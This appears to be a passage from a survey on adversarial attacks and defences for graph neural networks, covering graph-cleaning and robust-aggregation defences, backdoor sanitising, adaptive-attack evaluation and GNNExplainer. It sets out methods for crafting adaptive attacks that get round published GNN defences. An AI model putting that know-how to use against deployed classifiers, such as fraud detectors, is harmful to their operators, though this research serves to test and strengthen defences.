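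SVD-GCN's low-rank approximation can preserve an edge between two well-connected nodes, because the edge fits the patterns that the approximation keeps. Mujkanovic and colleagues scored each possible edge by how much of it the approximation would preserve, and the resulting attacks linked nodes of very high degree. They also found that effective attacks on an undefended GCN can change the large singular values, so the observation that motivated SVD-GCN does not hold for attacks in general.

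Both methods clean the graph once and then train on the result. Pro-GNN, from Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, learns a new matrix of edge weights, $S$, together with the weights $\theta$ of the GCN. It starts from the poisoned matrix $A$ and minimises

$$\|A-S\|_F^2 + \alpha\|S\|_1 + \beta\|S\|_* + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top \hat{L} X) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta, S).$$

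The first term keeps $S$ close to $A$. The second adds up the absolute values of the entries of $S$, which favours a graph with few edges, and the third adds up the singular values, which favours a low-rank one. The fourth, in which $\hat{L}$ is the normalised Laplacian of $S$, grows when heavily weighted edges join nodes with different features. The last is the usual training loss. In each round, Pro-GNN takes a gradient step on $S$, shrinks its singular values and then its entries, clips the entries to between 0 and 1, and updates $\theta$.

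After Metattack had changed 25% of the edges in Cora, a GCN was 47.5% accurate and Pro-GNN was 69.7% accurate. A GCN that ignored the edges reached 62.1%, so discarding the graph would have achieved about two-thirds of Pro-GNN's gain. Pro-GNN is also based on the assumption that an attack makes the graph denser, less smooth or higher in rank, and it penalises these properties. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that an attacker can add the same penalties to its own loss and so find harmful edges that Pro-GNN is unlikely to remove.

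### Changing how the model combines neighbours

A model can also judge its neighbours while it runs. GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGUARD*, designed as an addition to any GNN, recalculates the edge weights at every layer. Its input is the nodes' current vectors $h$, and it measures the similarity of two linked nodes by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$s_{uv} = \frac{h_u \cdot h_v}{\|h_u\|\,\|h_v\|}.$$

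GNNGuard divides the weight among a node's neighbours in proportion to their similarity to it, reserves a share for the node itself and prunes edges that look false. The paper describes a learned pruning rule, but Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the released code disables it and uses a fixed cut-off of 0.1. If a node has neighbours with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05, the cut-off removes the edge to the third. The paper's formula then gives weights of 0.40 and 0.27 to the other two and 0.33 to the node itself. GNNGuard blends these weights with those from the previous layer because a graph that changes abruptly between layers can make training unstable.

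GNNGuard compares vectors that the network has already processed, so it can detect more than shared words. Zhang and Zitnik also apply it to heterophilous graphs by comparing the nodes' structural roles, such as being the hub of a group, instead of their features. This works only if nodes with similar roles tend to be linked. On the citation networks, the attacks that Mujkanovic and colleagues built against GNNGuard joined nodes with very similar features. Compared with attacks on a GCN, more of the edges they changed joined nodes of the same class, which suggests that GNNGuard blocked some of the most harmful changes.

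Other defences replace the average itself. One extreme value can move a mean as far as the attacker likes, but it has little effect on a median. A true median is awkward to train through, so Geisler and colleagues use a smooth version called the Soft Median. It finds the median of the neighbours' vectors in each dimension, measures each neighbour's distance $c_j$ from that point and multiplies the neighbour's usual weight by a factor proportional to

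$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{c_j}{T\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. A high temperature $T$ gives almost the ordinary mean, and a low one leaves only the neighbours closest to the median.

In the first section's worked example, a planted node with a score of −3 lowered the mean of the target (0.2) and its neighbours (1 and 0.6) to −0.3. The median of the four scores is 0.4. With $T = 0.5$, the Soft Median gives the planted node less than 0.1% of the weight and comes to 0.51, so the prediction stays at class A. With two planted nodes, the Soft Median is 0.40. With three, half of the six scores come from planted nodes, so the median drops to −1.4 and the Soft Median to about −1.8.

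Statisticians call this limit the breakdown point, the smallest share of the inputs that an attacker must control to move the result arbitrarily far. For a mean of $n$ values it is $1/n$. For the Soft Median it approaches one half, the best possible value, as $n$ grows. The same is true of the earlier Soft Medoid from *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020). A high breakdown point protects nodes with many neighbours better than nodes with one or two, so Geisler and colleagues' full model, Soft-Median-GDC, first links each node to up to 64 others nearby. The guarantee only limits how far the result can move, so a few planted neighbours with unremarkable vectors can still change the prediction for a node close to the boundary between two classes.

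The Soft Median reduces an outlier's influence without removing it. RUNG, the model in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023), can remove it completely. An ordinary network first computes a vector $f_i^{(0)}$ for each node from its features alone. Ten aggregation layers then look for smoothed vectors $f_i$ that minimise, apart from a rescaling by degree,

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in E} \rho\big(\|f_i-f_j\|\big) + \lambda \sum_i \|f_i-f_i^{(0)}\|^2.$$

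The function $\rho$ determines how strongly an edge pulls its two ends together. If $\rho(y)=y^2$, the pull grows with the difference $y$, so the most different planted neighbours do the most damage. If $\rho(y)=y$, every edge pulls equally hard, and the errors from many planted edges add up. RUNG uses $\rho(y) = y - y^2/(2\gamma)$ up to $y=\gamma$ and a constant beyond it, so the pull is $1-y/\gamma$ until it reaches zero at $\gamma$, and stays zero after that. With $\gamma = 3$, a neighbour at a distance of 1 pulls with a strength of 0.67, and the planted node in the example, at a distance of 3.2 from the target, has no pull. RUNG also removes the influence of genuine neighbours at that distance, while a planted neighbour at a distance of 1 keeps most of its influence.

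### Changing the training

Adversarial training leaves the graph and the architecture alone and trains the model on attacked graphs:

$$\min_\theta \max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A', X), y\big).$$

Here $\Phi(A)$ is the set of graphs within the perturbation budget. *DeepRobust* (2020), a paper presenting a software library of attacks and defences, describes two alternating steps. The first searches for a perturbation that raises the loss, and the second updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed graph. The result is an ordinary GNN with different weights, robust only to the extent that the attacks used in training resemble those it later faces.

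The method also needs a clean graph to start from. If an attacker has already poisoned $A$, the defender trains the model to give the same answers on every graph close to the poisoned one. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that this may reinforce the attack. They also attributed the robustness gains reported until then to additional tricks, such as training the model on its own predicted labels.

*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports larger gains. Its attack, LR-BCD, extends PR-BCD by limiting the changes around each node, so that the model does not train on graphs in which the attack has completely rewired a few nodes. Against PR-BCD with a budget of 25%, this training raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for a GCN and 22.9 points for GPRGNN, which learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance. A formula fixes a GCN's edge weights, so training can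 do less to change how far a false edge spreads its influence.

GRAND alters the training data at random instead of searching for the worst case. It deletes the entire feature vector of randomly chosen nodes, then mixes the remaining features over several distances:

$$\bar{X} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} \hat{A}^k \tilde{X},$$

where $\tilde{X}$ is the feature matrix after the deletions. It repeats this a few times per training step and passes each version through the same small network. A second loss penalises disagreement between the versions. It averages their class probabilities, sharpens the average (0.6 and 0.4 might become 0.69 and 0.31) and pulls every version towards it. As *GRAND+* (2022), which adapts the method to large graphs, explains, this loss covers the unlabelled nodes as well.

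A model trained with random deletion cannot depend heavily on any one neighbour. But random deletion imitates missing information, whereas an attacker adds misleading information in chosen places. *Graph Random Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs* (2020), which introduced GRAND, shows that both parts of the method reduce overfitting on Cora, but less overfitting does not by itself mean that a model resists attacks. GRAND has no filter, and when Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked it, they could link nodes at least as dissimilar as those linked in attacks on a GCN.

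Two further methods, both borrowed from image classification, make the model's gradients smaller. Gradient regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} + \lambda \left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}}{\partial A}\right\|^2.$$

Penalising the slope of a node's score with respect to each edge weight during training makes the model respond less to slight changes in those weights. However, an attacker who adds an edge changes its weight from 0 to 1. Suppose a node's score is $0.6 - 0.9a^2$, where $a$ is the weight of a possible edge. The slope at $a=0$ is zero, so there is nothing to penalise, yet adding the edge lowers the score from 0.6 to −0.3.

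Defensive distillation trains two models in turn. The first learns from the labels, with its class scores divided by a temperature $T$ before softmax, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. The defender then uses the second model with $T=1$. If $T$ was 20 in training, the scores are no longer divided by 20, so a score gap that gave a probability of 0.88 now gives one of almost exactly 1, and the gradient of cross-entropy is almost exactly 0. An attack that follows this gradient stalls, but changing the temperature does not move the class boundaries. An attacker can still use a margin loss, which bypasses softmax, or rescale the scores as SGA does. Distillation helps against those attacks only if training on the first model's probabilities gave the second model better boundaries.

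### What a filter misses and what it removes

Jaccard filtering, SVD-GCN and GNNGuard were each designed around a trait that known attacks share. For instance, Wu and colleagues saw that planted edges join papers with different words, so they deleted edges of that kind. Harmful edges without the trait remain, and an attacker can evade the filter by choosing only from edges it would not catch. This restriction may weaken the attack, to a degree that depends on how closely the trait matches the harm an edge does. Filters also do not restore edges that an attack deletes.

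Filtering also removes genuine edges. Even in Cora-ML, a graph with strong homophily, about 20% of the edges join papers from different classes. A filter that removed every such edge would delete roughly 1,000 genuine ones, four times as many as an attacker with a 5% budget could add. Losing them does little harm on a citation network, where links between classes tend to worsen a GCN's predictions anyway.

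In a heterophilous graph, where linked nodes tend to differ, a filter that removes edges between dissimilar nodes can remove evidence that the model needs. For example, a fraudulent account's links to legitimate ones may reveal that it is fraudulent. Raising the filter's threshold to catch more planted edges also removes more of these useful links. The Soft Median and RUNG have the same problem because they reduce the weight of a neighbour that differs from the rest, even though they delete nothing from the graph.

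### RGDM: adding nodes instead of removing edges

*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) dilutes the attack by adding new labelled nodes to the poisoned graph, leaving every planted edge in place. It generates the nodes with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise, step by step, into realistic samples.

RGDM (Robust Graph Diffusion Model) first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each node and its links into a short vector and reconstructs them from it. A learned mask drops suspicious edges during this stage, and a penalty pushes the vectors towards low rank. A diffusion model then generates new vectors for each class, and the autoencoder's decoder turns them into nodes with features, labels and edges to existing nodes. The defender can train any GNN on the enlarged graph. The main assumption is that the generator learns the graph's clean structure even though it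 is trained only on the poisoned version.

After Metattack had changed 25% of the edges in Cora, SG-GSR, an existing robust GNN, was 77.8% accurate. Adding nodes with DoG, an earlier diffusion method, lowered its accuracy to 75.6%, while RGDM's mask, penalty and decoder raised it to 79.1%. Gains on the other three graphs were between 1.0 and 2.6 points. At the same attack strength, RGDM also raised accuracy by about 2.5 points on each of two heterophilous graphs. Training the autoencoder on one high-end GPU took about two and a half hours for PubMed and seven and a half for OGB-arXiv.

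The gain was much larger for an ordinary GCN on Cora, where accuracy rose from 47.5% to 61.4%. But a GCN that ignored all edges reached 62.1% in Jin and colleagues' Pro-GNN experiments, and it also beat the GCN with RGDM on CiteSeer and PubMed. The two papers report the same accuracy for the undefended GCN on each of the three graphs, so the comparison is probably fair. On these graphs, RGDM made a GCN less vulnerable to poisoned edges, but not enough to make using the edges better than ignoring them.

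Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew the whole method and could alter the enlarged graph, including the edges of the synthetic nodes, with the same number of changes as before. On Cora, SG-GSR was 74.8% accurate without RGDM and 77.8% with it. When the attacker also used gradients through the edge mask, RGDM's advantage shrank from 3.0 points to 2.4. It shrank on the other three graphs too but remained positive.

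Both versions lowered SG-GSR's accuracy more than the standard attack did, and the extra drop was larger without RGDM than with it. This may be because the synthetic nodes help, or because the attacks missed RGDM's own weak points. Neither version used gradients through the diffusion model's sampling, so a stronger adaptive attack may well exist.

### Removing backdoors

A defender against backdoors has to find the trigger nodes, because the model behaves normally until one appears. Comparing neighbours is not enough, since newer attacks generate triggers that resemble the nodes they attach to. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks*, combine three tests in a method called MAD (Multidimensional Anomaly Detection):

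- The first flags nodes whose feature values have an unusually large standard deviation, because the small networks that generate triggers tend to produce unnatural values.
- The second trains a GCN and flags edges whose two ends have very different vectors in it.
- The third trains a separate GNN and flags nodes that it classifies with extreme confidence, since a trigger must push its target strongly towards one class.

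MAD deletes the flagged nodes and edges and leaves a smaller graph for training. Zhao and colleagues tested it against four attacks. The hardest to detect, DPGBA, makes triggers whose features follow the same distribution as those of normal nodes. On Cora, DPGBA succeeded on 97.7% of its targets without a defence and on 90.2% after a filter had removed edges between dissimilar nodes. MAD reduced this to 0.5%. Accuracy on clean nodes was 84.1% with MAD and 83.6% without a defence. With MAD, no attack succeeded on more than 3.8% of its targets on any of the four datasets.

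The thresholds are crude. On PubMed, each of the two node tests flags 3% of the nodes, or about 590, although the attacker poisoned only 40 nodes. With the usual three nodes per trigger, at least 470 of those 590 must be genuine. Losing them does little harm on PubMed, but it might on a small graph or in a rare class. An attacker could also train the trigger generator to keep feature variation and confidence within the normal range. Zhao and colleagues tested only existing attacks, none of which was designed to evade MAD's three tests.

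## How robustness is measured, and what adaptive attacks and standard protocols found

Researchers tested most of the defences above against attacks designed for an undefended GCN. Such tests show little about how well a defence works against an attacker who knows it and plans around it. Two large studies re-examined the defences and reached seemingly conflicting results on GNNGuard. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that it offers no meaningful protection beyond that of a plain GCN, while Ngo and colleagues ranked it as the best defence on graphs with homophily. Most of the conflict arises because the two groups assumed different attackers.

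### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A model's robustness at a budget $\Delta$ is its accuracy on the worst graph that the budget allows:

$$R(\Delta) = \min_{A' \in \Phi_\Delta(A)} \mathrm{acc}\big(f(A')\big),$$

where $\Phi_\Delta(A)$ contains every graph that differs from $A$ by at most $\Delta$ edges. An attack finds one graph in this set. Accuracy on that graph cannot be lower than the minimum, so it is an upper bound on $R(\Delta)$. If an attack lowers accuracy to 50%, the model's robustness is 50% or less. If accuracy stays at 80%, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak, and the figure alone does not show which.

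In the first worked example, an attacker who tried only deletions might conclude that the node was safe at any budget, although adding one edge changes its class. A certificate instead gives a lower bound on robustness.

Researchers working on image classifiers met this problem first. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial images. A year later, Athalye and colleagues broke seven of the nine defences they studied. Those seven had worked by depriving attackers of useful gradients. Adaptive attacks then became the expected test for image defences, but almost nobody who proposed a defence for GNNs used them.

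### Designing attacks for seven defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues applied the lesson to graphs in a paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. They sorted 49 published defences by what each one changes (the graph, the training or the architecture) and how it does so. They chose seven to attack, favouring highly cited methods with public code. They made the choice before running any experiments, so they could not select only the defences that turned out to be easy to break.

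The seven defenses are Jaccard filtering, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN, GRAND, GNNGuard, Soft-Median-GDC and RGCN. RGCN, also called RobustGCN, gives every hidden value of a node a mean and a variance, and reduces the weight of values with high variance. Mujkanovic and colleagues left out adversarial training, partly because an adaptive poisoning attack on it would have to differentiate through many smaller attacks.

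They describe the design of an adaptive attack in six steps:

1. Work out how the defence operates, for instance whether it filters edges before training or adds terms to the loss.
2. Look for obvious weaknesses. One way is to reuse edges that worked against a similar model. Another is to try every single edge change around a target, keep the most damaging one and repeat.
3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model itself, starting with a cheap one such as FGA and moving on to PGD. For poisoning, compute the gradients through training.
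4. Fix the gradients by replacing or removing any component that blocks or distorts them.
5. Replace cross-entropy with a loss based on the margin between classes.
6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as the step size and the number of steps.

The changes in step 4 apply only during the search. For the final test, the attacker restores the full defence and measures its accuracy on the altered graph.

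Step 3 led to Meta-PGD, which, unlike Metattack, can revise early choices. It sometimes stalled when it started from the clean graph, so Mujkanovic and colleagues often started it from a graph that another attack had altered. Meta-PGD was slightly more successful than Metattack overall, though not in every case.

GNNGuard shows why step 4 matters. Its cut-off gives zero weight to any edge between dissimilar nodes, so the gradient gives an attacker no information about those edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues rearranged GNNGuard's calculation so that every pair of nodes kept a gradient. They also raised a small constant in one of its formulas, which prevented numerical errors from dividing by tiny numbers.

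SVD-GCN needed a larger change, because gradients through a singular value decomposition are unstable. If $\delta A$ is the attacker's change to the graph and $L$ is the low-rank approximation, the attack replaces $L(A+\delta A)$ with

$$L(A) + \delta A \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ii}+P_{jj}).$$

Here $\circ$ is entrywise multiplication, and $P$ is the projection onto the patterns that the approximation keeps. The approximation mostly preserves edges with a large $W_{ij}$, so the search favours them. $L(A)$ and $W$ depend only on the clean graph, so the attacker doesn't need to differentiate through the decomposition.

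Attacking Pro-GNN took more trial and error. The edges that PGD found did little damage unless the defender trained with the same random seed as the attacker. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by training several copies of the model with different seeds and attacking a randomly chosen copy at each step. They also dropped Pro-GNN's low-rank penalty from these copies, so training took much less computation, without weakening the attack.

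It took about half an hour to develop a first working attack on Jaccard filtering and three days to develop one on SVD-GCN. These are specialists' times, but they are short enough that we could reasonably expect the designer of a new defence to make the same effort.

### Accuracy over a range of budgets

Comparing models at a single budget can be misleading, since one model may be better after a few changes and worse after many. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked each model at a series of budgets and kept the most damaging attack at each. This gives a curve $c(b)$ of accuracy at budget $b$, and the area under it summarises robustness in one number.

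For attacks on single nodes, they used budgets of up to twice the target's degree, by which point nearly every prediction had changed. Attacks on the whole test set have no such natural end, because accuracy keeps falling as the budget grows. For these, they stopped at the budget $b_0$ where the model becomes no better than an ordinary neural network that ignores the edges. Beyond that point, a defender would do better to discard the graph. If the ordinary network's accuracy is $a_{\text{MLP}}$, the relative area under the curve (RAUC) is

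$$\mathrm{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db,$$

which they rescale so that 0% matches the ordinary network and 100% means perfect accuracy.

Suppose the ordinary network is 60% accurate. One GNN's accuracy falls linearly from 84% on the clean graph to 60% when the attacker has changed 10% of the edges, so its area before rescaling is $24 \times 10/2 = 120$. Another GNN's accuracy falls linearly from 80% to 60% when the attacker has changed 14% of the edges, so its area is $20 \times 14/2 = 140$. The second GNN has the higher RAUC despite its lower clean accuracy. A defence that reduced clean accuracy much more would not have this advantage.

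### What the adaptive attacks found

On Cora-ML and CiteSeer, adaptive attacks lowered the area measures by 40% on average compared with attacks designed for a plain GCN. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. For attacks on the whole test set, a 40% drop means that defences lost about 40% of their measured advantage over a network that ignores the edges, not that accuracy fell by 40 percentage points.

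Almost half of the defences were less robust than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about equal to it. SVD-GCN did worst, and changing 2% of the edges in Cora-ML brought its accuracy below 24%. GRAND and the Soft Median model kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their designers had reported. The results also depended on the graph, with GRAND doing better on CiteSeer than on Cora-ML.

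The comparison with the GCN could be unfair if the attacks on one side were better than those on the other, but any such bias probably favours the defences. Researchers have refined attacks on GCNs for years, so the GCN's measured robustness is likely to be close to its true value, while better attacks on the newer defences may still appear. Mujkanovic and colleagues also tuned the defences to resist adaptive attacks without losing clean accuracy, because many did poorly with their designers' settings, and they tuned the GCN in the same way.

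A more serious limitation is that nearly all the evidence comes from two small citation networks. On OGB-arXiv, a cosine-similarity filter helped against an attack designed for a GCN, but under an adaptive attack the filtered model did slightly worse than a GCN. This fits the main result, although it was a single run with one defence.

### A reusable set of altered graphs

Mujkanovic and colleagues published the graphs their attacks produced so that others could test a new defence without designing an attack. They also tested each attack on the models it was not designed for. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack designed for a model damaged it most, but attacks designed for other models often came close, especially those designed for Pro-GNN.

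If any graph in the set removes a new defence's advantage, the defence is not robust in the worst case. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a defence is robust. For example, SVD-GCN would partly pass if the set left out the graphs designed for it, even though an attack made for it defeats it almost completely.

GPromptShield (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025), a defence for pre-trained models, later used the set. It builds on prompt tuning, which keeps a model's weights fixed and adapts it to a new task by learning small additions to the node features, called prompts. GPromptShield gives separate prompts to nodes that look vulnerable, such as those with few neighbours or with neighbours unlike themselves. An alternative method in the paper first trains a network without using the graph's edges, then learns the prompts using that network's most confident predictions as extra labels.

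Song and colleagues tested both methods on graphs from the set that were altered to attack SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard filtering. With five labelled nodes per class and a model pre-trained with GraphMAE, the version with extra labels was 63–66% accurate on the altered graphs. None of the four existing prompt methods they tried with the same pre-training exceeded 51%. They describe these attacks as adaptive, but the graphs were not designed to attack GPromptShield. For GPromptShield they are transferred attacks, so the result shows only that it passes the minimum test.

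### A standard protocol for attackers who do not know the defence

The Graph Robustness Benchmark, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2021, was an earlier attempt to make results comparable. It mainly covers evasion attacks on all test nodes together. Ngo and colleagues point out that it leaves out attacks on chosen nodes, poisoning, and the difference between homophilous and heterophilous graphs. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, all its attacks are transferred from other models.

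Ngo and colleagues tried to fill the first three gaps. They tested six published attacks (FGA, Nettack, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA and GOttack) and a simple baseline of their own on four undefended GNNs and nine defended ones. They used three homophilous graphs (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed), two heterophilous networks of Wikipedia pages (Chameleon and Squirrel), and OGB-arXiv to test whether the methods scale.

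The study took 453,461 training runs, 354,501 of them to choose settings for the models. For each of five random splits of a graph, Ngo and colleagues trained a model on clean data with many combinations of settings and kept the combination with the best validation accuracy. They chose settings for the attackers' surrogate models in the same way. They then trained the model three times with the chosen settings and attacked 50 test nodes that it had classified correctly, one node at a time, with budgets of one to five edges. For OGB-arXiv they used only its one fixed split.

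Selecting models separately from the final test, rather than using fixed settings, changed the measured misclassification rate by 5.2 percentage points on average. When SGA poisoned the training graph of a GIN on Cora or CiteSeer, the selected model misclassified about 15 percentage points more of the targets than the fixed model. But on PubMed, selection often made GraphSAGE harder to attack. A paper that attacks only one fixed model may therefore report an effect that depends partly on the settings.

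### Which nodes to attack

The choice of target nodes affects the results even more. Many earlier papers followed Nettack in choosing ten nodes with high classification margins, ten with low margins and twenty at random. Most nodes in a citation network have few neighbours, so this method includes few high-degree nodes. Ngo and colleagues instead chose the ten nodes with the highest degree, the ten with the lowest, the ten with the highest and lowest margins respectively, and ten at random. This lowered the attacks' measured success by 9.8 points on average, and by 15 points on PubMed.

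Even without a defence, the models misclassified only 5–28% of the high-degree targets after poisoning. In evasion tests on Cora, three of the strongest attacks succeeded on 88% of nodes with one neighbour and 18% of nodes with 15 neighbours.

Mujkanovic and colleagues found no such advantage for high-degree nodes in attacks on single nodes, because they gave the attacker a budget proportional to the target's degree. An attacker who could change one edge at a node with one neighbour could change five at a node with five, and succeeded equally often on both. Both results agree with the toy model in the first section, in which the total score needed to change a prediction grows with the number of neighbours. A fixed budget is more realistic if every fake link is equally hard for the attacker to create, and a proportional one if the main limit is how many new links an account can gain before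 it looks suspicious.

### A nearly random attack

The baseline, L1D-RND, needs no gradients or surrogate model. For each change, it randomly selects whether to add or remove an edge. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and connects the target to the sampled node with the most neighbours. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and removes the edge to the sampled neighbour whose neighbourhood has the largest sum of feature values.

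Ngo and colleagues report that L1D-RND was the most damaging of the seven attacks in 19 of 45 evasion settings with a defence, and in 18 of 45 poisoning settings. They argue that this calls into question how much the more complex attacks have achieved. But on undefended models in the homophilous graphs, L1D-RND had the worst average rank of the seven. The published attacks in these tests chose their edges using an undefended surrogate, and many of those edges lose their effect when a defence is present. L1D-RND has less effect to lose, so its relative success partly reflects how badly the other attacks transferred.

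L1D-RND also exposed a weakness in GRAND, one of the best-performing defences in Mujkanovic and colleagues' study. It was the best attack against GRAND in 26 of 30 settings. When the attacks poisoned Cora with two changed edges per target, GRAND misclassified 64% of targets under L1D-RND and 34% under Nettack. With one changed edge, L1D-RND did more than twice as much damage to GRAND as to a plain GCN. This may be because GRAND mixes features over several steps, so a link to a hub exposes the target to a large part of the graph.

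### Large and heterophilous graphs

Ngo and colleagues stopped any job that ran for more than 120 hours. Under that limit, they could fully test only three attacks (L1D-RND, PR-BCD and SGA) and two undefended models (GCN and GraphSAGE) on OGB-arXiv. FGA and PGD ran out of memory, and Nettack took about 21 minutes per target to choose a single edge. None of the defences has a result on this graph, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they work at that scale.

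SGA was the strongest of the three attacks there. With five changed edges, it caused a GCN to misclassify 59% of targets, compared with 39% for PR-BCD. Geisler and colleagues reported the opposite order, which is another sign that rankings depend on the test procedure.

The ranking of attacks also changed between homophilous and heterophilous graphs. Nettack was the best attack on undefended models in the homophilous graphs. In an evasion test on Squirrel, a heterophilous graph, changing one edge with Nettack made a GCN misclassify only 2% of targets, compared with 70% for PR-BCD. An attack that works well on citation networks may therefore greatly overstate a model's robustness on heterophilous graphs.

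On Chameleon, GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of exactly zero under every attack and at every budget because it had deleted all the edges. Linked pages in this dataset tend to be dissimilar, so none of the links passed its filter. The attacks target only nodes that the model classified correctly beforehand, so a model that uses no edges automatically scores zero, however inaccurate it is. RAUC would reveal the problem because it measures the advantage over a network that doesn't use the graph.

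GNNGuard's results on Squirrel are also hard to interpret. Under five of the seven attacks, it misclassified 35.7% of targets after one edge was changed and almost the same share after five, so the rate probably reflects something other than the attack. RUNG, which Ngo and colleagues rank as the best defence on heterophilous graphs, had evasion rates of around 2% after one change. Those rates need similar care because RUNG also removes the influence of neighbours that differ strongly from a node.

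### Why GNNGuard looks weak in one study and strong in the other

GNNGuard's results on the homophilous graphs are more informative. When one edge was changed, GNNGuard misclassified an average of 5.01% of targets under evasion and 5.92% under poisoning. In the same tests, the published attacks caused a plain GCN to misclassify 23–36%. The choice of targets cannot explain the gap between GNNGuard and the GCN, because Ngo and colleagues used the same selection rule for both models. With five changed edges, GNNGuard's average over both kinds of attack rose to 17.6%.

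| | Mujkanovic and colleagues | Ngo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows about GNNGuard | Everything | Nothing |
| Budget for one node | Up to twice its degree | One to five edges |
| Attacks on the whole test set | Yes | No |
| How they chose model settings | Clean accuracy and robustness | Clean accuracy only |
| GNNGuard on homophilous graphs | No meaningful gain over a GCN | Lowest average error of the defences |

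The most important difference is probably whether the attacker knew about the defense. Attacks designed for a GCN mostly add edges between dissimilar nodes, which GNNGuard removes or weakens. The attacks designed for GNNGuard avoided adding such edges and deleted more existing ones. Both results can be correct, because GNNGuard blocks most attacks from someone who does not expect it but offers little protection against someone who does.

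Ngo and colleagues included one adaptive attack, a version of PR-BCD that used the defended model's gradients. Its results differed only marginally from those of the ordinary version, which they took as support for their approach. However, they tested it only on RobustGCN and on ElasticGNN, which limits the influence of very different neighbours. They did not test it on GNNGuard.

The adaptive attack was also sometimes weaker than the ordinary one. In evasion tests on Cora with two changed edges, RobustGCN misclassified 49% of targets under the adaptive attack and 58% under the ordinary one. An attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the ordinary attack, so the best adaptive attack must cause at least 58% of targets to be misclassified. This adaptive attack therefore needed more work, perhaps of the kind in steps 4 to 6 of Mujkanovic and colleagues' method.

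One reason to assume a fully informed attacker is that defenders cannot control what attackers learn. GNNGuard's code and cut-off, for example, are public. Even without seeing the model, an attacker who suspects a similarity filter could restrict the attack to links between similar nodes. Testing with full knowledge also makes comparisons between defences fairer, since a defence cannot gain an advantage just because the attacker was unprepared for it.

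The case for assuming an uninformed attacker is that few real attackers have white-box access. A bank choosing a fraud model may care more about the attacks it is likely to face than about the worst possible one. For this reason, Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that transferred attacks matter for security. If most fraudsters use standard tools, a defence that cuts their success rate from around 30% to 5% is worth having.

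The adaptive result should carry more weight in judging a claim that a defence makes a GNN robust, because one successful attack is enough to refute the claim. Ngo and colleagues' figures are better for estimating how much a defence helps against attackers who do not adapt, and that benefit may shrink as the defence becomes widely known. Neither study measured the intermediate case, in which the attacker guesses the type of defence but cannot see the model.

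## How explanation methods work and how their output is scored

Error rates do not show what a prediction depends on, as GNNGuard's results on Chameleon illustrate. Most explainers are post-hoc, meaning that they measure how a trained GNN's output responds to changes in the input, without changing its weights. To explain the prediction for one node, they search that node's computation graph, the part of the graph that can affect the prediction.

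### GNNExplainer: a new mask for each prediction

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, presented the method that most later work uses as its baseline. It looks for a small subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the model's prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S,\, X=X_S).$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty about the class. $H(Y)$ is constant because the model is already trained, so the best subgraph is the one on which the model is most certain. Because a model can be certain of the wrong class, Ying and colleagues optimise a version that uses the cross-entropy for one chosen class, usually the class $\hat{y}$ that the model predicted on the full graph.

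A computation graph with 30 edges has about a billion subgraphs, too many to test one by one. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a mask value $m_{ij}=\sigma(M_{ij})$, where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It multiplies the adjacency matrix $A_c$ of the computation graph by the mask, entry by entry, and minimises

$$-\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A_c \odot \sigma(M),\, X_c\big) + \lambda_1 \sum m_{ij} + \lambda_2 \sum h(m_{ij}),$$

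where $h(m) = -m\log m-(1-m)\log(1-m)$.

The second term is a size penalty, without which the mask could keep every edge. Ying and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.005. The third is an entropy penalty, which is 0.69 for a mask value of 0.5 and 0.06 for a value of 0.99, so it pushes each value towards 0 or 1. Gradient descent adjusts the mask for 100–300 rounds. Replacing whole subgraphs with fractional edges relies on a convexity assumption that neural networks do not meet, and Ying and colleagues justify the replacement by the quality of the results.

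In the first section's worked example, the target had a score of 0.2 and neighbours $u$ and $v$ had scores of 1 and 0.6. Suppose the toy model gives class A a probability of $\sigma(5s)$, where $s$ is the mean score.

| Edges kept | Mean score | Probability of A | Cross-entropy | Loss with size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ and $v$ | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.059 |
| $u$ only | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
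| $v$ only | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| None | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

The best mask keeps only the edge to $u$. With a size weight of 0.3 instead of 0.005, the best mask would keep no edges. The explanation therefore depends on the explainer's settings as well as the model.

GNNExplainer can also learn a mask over features. Setting a masked feature to zero is misleading if zero is informative, for example when it means that a word is absent. GNNExplainer therefore replaces masked features with values drawn from the data.

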